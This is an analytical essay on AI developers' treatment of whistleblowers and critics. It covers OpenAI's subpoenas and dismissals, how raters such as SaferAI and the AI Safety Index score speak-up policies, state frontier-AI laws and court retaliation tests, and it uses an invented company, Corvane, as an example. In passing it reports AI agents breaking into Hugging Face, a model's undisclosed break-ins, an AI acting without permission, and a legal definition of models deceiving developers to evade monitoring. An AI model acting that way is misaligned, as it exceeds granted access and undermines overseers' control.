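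OpenAI's "hack" accusation comes closer to DARVO than anything it said publicly about its three researchers. OpenAI disputed the claim, accused its accuser and cast itself as the victim of something that sounded like a crime. It had a reasonable argument, because it matters whether ordinary users would ever see ChatGPT copy an article or whether that takes thousands of contrived attempts. But it could have made that argument without the word "hack". Typing odd prompts into a public chatbot is very different from what OpenAI's own agents did to Hugging Face two years later.

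In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) is about one of them, Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI said it needed the documents for its legal fight with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring, and that it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

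OpenAI's reason had some merit, since Musk runs a competing AI company and a secret alliance between him and supposedly independent critics would have been relevant to both the court and the public. But the subpoena also asked for Encode's communications about the California law, which had much less to do with Musk. A large company can send such a demand at little cost, but a group of three people may have to spend weeks and a good part of its budget answering it. The demand could therefore intimidate Encode even if OpenAI's lawyers had sent it for a legitimate purpose.

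Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that this did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. His criticism deserves more weight than a rival's or a campaigner's because he had something to lose by making it and nothing obvious to gain. About four months later, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Someone who already suspected OpenAI of retaliation could easily see the change as more of it, but Achiam kept a senior title, and the timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI retaliated.

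### What people already believed about OpenAI

Most outsiders who discussed the October dismissals believed the researchers, and thezvi says this was to be expected given OpenAI's track record. Girish Sastry, another former employee, wrote that OpenAI "throws around vague explanations" and waits for people to forget. Calvin, who called the timing of the departures terrible, had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas a year earlier, and few of these people were neutral to begin with.

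They most readily cite the precedent of Leopold Aschenbrenner. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI did tell him what he was being fired for, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. If OpenAI's lawyers drew the same conclusion, they had a reason to be vague in 2026, whether or not the new dismissals were fair.

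People can reasonably judge a company partly on its record, as Coombs expects them to. In terms of Bayes' rule, the record sets the odds before the company has said anything. But people need to be careful about what they count as part of the record. Outsiders never learned for certain why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner or Beiermeister. Someone who believed the two because of an existing distrust of OpenAI, and who now distrusts OpenAI because of how it treated them, has counted the same suspicion twice.

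The 2024 exit terms are better evidence because they don't depend on a former employee's word. Altman admitted that they existed and were wrong. They show that OpenAI once used the threat of losing equity to discourage criticism, which should make people somewhat more willing to believe that it would do something similar again. They are much weaker evidence of whether Balesni, Korbak and Wang mishandled information.

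## How raters, lawmakers and courts assess a developer's response

Many people who judged OpenAI's dismissals relied on their existing opinion of the company. Rating groups, lawmakers and courts work from written criteria that they are supposed to apply equally to every company. This should make them harder to sway with an apology or a rumour, but they still depend on the evidence they can get.

### Scoring "speak-up culture"

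Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion, "speak-up culture", covers whether staff can report concerns safely.

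Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on it. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI 25%, and most of the others 10% or less. Anthropic had promised to provide an anonymous reporting channel, protect people from retaliation, and not use non-disparagement terms to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public.

The speak-up culture criterion probably has little effect on a company's total score. It is one of three criteria under risk culture, which is one of six parts of governance. Governance is one of four equally weighted dimensions. If the parts and criteria also counted equally, speak-up culture would make up 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/3 of the total, or about 1.4%. Stelling and colleagues weight the criteria by importance, so the true share will differ, but OpenAI still came second overall.

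The researchers accepted only the frameworks as evidence. OpenAI lost marks because it does not promise in its framework to protect people who report concerns from retaliation, although it does in a separate policy. xAI did well because it promises whistleblower protections in its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not keep such promises, citing xAI's release of Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had led people to expect. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is awkward because G42 tied for the top score.

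### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence, including codes of conduct, news reports and companies' answers to a survey. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the index's July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts grades nine companies.

The institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gave no points where it found no information. The table shows scores on some of these items for five companies. The other four companies averaged 0.5 or less.

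| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Lists and bans forms of retaliation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Says that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Watches for retaliation for a year after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
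| Measures how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

xAI's 1.0 out of ten is hard to recognise as the same company's 75%, and OpenAI has full marks here for the very promise that SaferAI could not find. The two groups read different documents, so a score means little unless you know what the raters read. Google even averaged slightly more than OpenAI without having a public whistleblowing policy, partly because it described its policy in the survey. The institute says it cannot verify such answers and has to assume they are true.

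A company can therefore score well for its written policy and still treat people who report concerns badly. Meta got full marks for banning retaliation, but it also obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The index has a separate indicator for a company's track record, and the panel said that Meta's conduct had lowered its governance grade, a D+. The panel found similar mismatches between policy and track record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

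The track record is only a partial remedy, because it includes only cases that became public. The institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that their staff are content or afraid. The institute also treats a lack of leaks as a good sign, but a company could prevent leaks by frightening its staff. Some cases are also disputed, such as Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal, which the panel counted against OpenAI.

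Sneha Revanur, one of the seven panellists, founded Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The Future of Life Institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest. Individual grades are confidential and not every panellist grades every domain, so readers can't tell whether Revanur graded OpenAI's governance.

Two other indicators cover how a company responded to each major safety incident, which is new, and whether it reports serious incidents to governments. Reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" a case in which its AI acted without permission. But panellists give one grade for a whole domain and choose their own weights. The new indicator shares its domain with safety benchmarks, watermarking and military use, so nobody can tell how much a good response raised the grade. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before that summer's break-ins.

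### AIWI's review of OpenAI's policy

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks, looked more closely at OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* summarises three problems from its preliminary evaluation:

- The protections against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding.
- OpenAI does not promise that it won't use attorney–client privilege to keep its investigations out of court.
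- It is unclear how far the people who handle reports are separate from the legal department, human resources and executives.

The first problem makes OpenAI's full marks for banning retaliation less meaningful, because a ban protects employees much less if they can't enforce it. The second would let OpenAI investigate a complaint and keep the findings from the person who made it. AIWI supported the Future of Life Institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

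Neither assessment can show what happens to people who use the policy. Developers could provide some of that evidence by publishing how many reports they receive, what they do about them and how many of the people who made them still work at the company a year later. The Future of Life Institute points out that companies such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are much more open about their internal reporting systems.

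### What three state laws require

Lawmakers can require developers to provide information that raters can only request. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three place their main duties on developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York deadline in the table comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

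| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Retaliation | Banned by the act | Banned by the state's general labour law | Banned by the act |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

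These deadlines look strict next to the seven weeks that Google kept quiet about its model's break-ins, but they apply to very few incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
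- A catastrophic risk comes true. The act defines this as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

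Corvane's leaked files would not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it met the fourth definition. Lawyers could dispute at length whether it did.

Even a reported incident may stay hidden from most third parties. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Officials can judge the developer's response, but the public has to rely on what the company chooses to say.

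California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. This gives a large developer a reason to avoid false denials even when it expects to get away with them, though $1 million is a small sum for such a company.

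California lawmakers weakened the act before they passed it. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, they also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Illinois kept its audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the first audits in 2028. Developers will have to publish redacted versions of the audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, which requires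 them to run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The auditors may therefore be able to find out whether anyone answers the reports made through the channel, which is much more useful than knowing that a policy promises an answer.

### How a court decides a retaliation claim

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe, even mistakenly, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that the developer has broken the act.

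The list of recipients leaves out newspapers and private evaluators, so the researchers OpenAI dismissed would probably have a better claim under SB 53 based on what they told executives than on their contact with METR. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the ban on restrictive agreements for mentioning only agreements that stop covered employees from making a disclosure. Other California whistleblower law still applies, including to employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover.

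If the employee sues, the court applies a test in two stages, which FindLaw reproduces from the state's Labor Code:

1. The employee must show that reporting was a contributing factor in the punishment. The standard is a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not.
2. The burden then moves to the developer, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had never reported anything.

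In many other American employment cases, once the employer has offered a legitimate reason for its action, the employee has to prove that the reason is a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court ruled that employees suing under the state's general whistleblower law don't have to meet this harder test. SB 53 uses nearly the same wording as that law, so courts will probably read it the same way.

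Evidence of pretext still helps at both stages. Employers seldom write down that they are firing someone for reporting, so courts have to infer it from circumstances:

- **Timing.** A dismissal soon after a report suggests a connection. It suggests much less if the employer had already started investigating the employee before the report.
- **Inconsistent reasons.** An employer that blames poor performance in the dismissal letter and a security breach in court may be making up reasons as it goes along, though it can also have two honest ones.
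- **Unequal treatment.** If colleagues did the same thing, reported nothing and kept their jobs, the stated reason looks weak.

Evidence that a company treated a whistleblower worse than similar employees who made no report comes closest to showing what would have happened without the report. Outsiders can rarely check this, but a court can order the company to produce other employees' personnel files.

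Illinois bans retaliation in similar terms, but according to BillTrack50's summary, SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue under the act. An Illinois employee would have to sue under another law or persuade the state to enforce the act.

### An invented dismissal under SB 53

Corvane's original engineer would not qualify for protection under SB 53, because the law does not cover disclosures to newspapers and the leak of a client's files is far from catastrophic.

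Suppose a second engineer, whose job is to assess catastrophic risks, emails her manager on 2 March to say that Corvane has released a model without the hacking test its safety framework promises. On 9 March the manager tells a colleague, "We can't have her in the next review." On 20 March Corvane fires her for copying test logs to her home laptop. She did copy them, and this broke company policy. Assume that Corvane is large enough for the whole act to apply.

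| What the court asks | Evidence | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the act cover her? | Her job is to assess catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Did she tell a protected recipient? | Her manager has authority over her | Yes |
| Did she have reasonable cause? | The framework promises the test, and she found no record of one | Yes, even if someone had run it without telling her |
| Did her report contribute to the dismissal? | The 18-day gap and the manager's message | Probably |
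| Would Corvane have fired her anyway? | The copied logs, and how it treated others who did the same | It depends on the others |

If Corvane's records showed that two colleagues had copied logs in the same way as the employee and received only a warning, Corvane would almost certainly lose. If it had fired all four people who had copied logs this way before, none of whom had reported anything, it might well win, even though her manager resented the report.

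The standard of proof matters most in cases between these two. If the court thought there was a 65% chance that Corvane would have fired her anyway, Corvane would win under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. It should lose under SB 53, which requires clear and convincing evidence, meaning a high probability. Courts don't set an exact percentage, but 65% is unlikely to be enough.

She could therefore win despite having broken a rule and being wrong about the test. Third parties would learn from a judgment in her favour how Corvane treated her, but they'd still need other evidence to find out whether the model was dangerous.

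A final judgment can take years, but SB 53 lets a court issue a temporary order earlier if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law. In deciding whether to do so, the court must consider whether the case would frighten the whistleblower's colleagues out of reporting. This is sensible because colleagues will decide whether it's safe to speak long before a trial ends.

### Evaluators inside the companies

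Outside evaluators with access to a developer's staff and records can see some of the conduct that policy ratings miss. The terms of their access determine how much of it they can disclose. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Two agreements in autumn 2026 improved on this.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI's four embedded assessors each work within an agreed scope, so METR can look around more freely at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Broad access matters most after a failure, because evaluators don't know in advance which team ignored a warning.

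Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Nearly everything inside an AI company could be described as confidential, so the extent of the redactions depends largely on how OpenAI uses this power. A delay may be almost as damaging as a redaction if the report comes out after people have stopped paying attention.

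Apollo must confirm what OpenAI's staff tell it before publishing. This requirement may matter more for judging retaliation, because it could be impossible to confirm a frightened employee's account of a manager's threats without exposing that employee.

METR's terms are better for outsiders, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and a bank can't send its examiners away.

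### Written criteria and the experiments

These criteria leave out some of what influenced participants in the experiments. Hexxa's caring apology improved its reputation, but none of the three states requires a developer to apologise, and developers get no credit for an apology under the whistleblowing items in the AI Safety Index. SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. These details are closer to information about what happened, which Page found mattered far more than matching the response to the crisis.

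The law also treats motives more sensibly than Barnes and colleagues' participants, who rated a claim lower because of the scientist's financial interest. Protection under SB 53 depends on whether an employee had reasonable cause for a report, so an engineer with a grudge would still be protected if she had good reason to believe that Corvane had skipped a test. A court might consider the grudge when deciding whether to believe her testimony, but it wouldn't change what the test records showed.

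Participants in the experiments thought badly of companies over a biased recruiting tool and an unhelpful chatbot, but the state laws cover little short of death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. Most AI failures will be less serious than that, and for those the public's judgement may be the only one a developer faces.

Nobody has shown that developers that score high on whistleblowing policy later treat whistleblowers better than those that score low. Raters could test this by comparing each year's scores with later court findings and confidential staff surveys, but the index covers only nine companies, so learning much would take many years.
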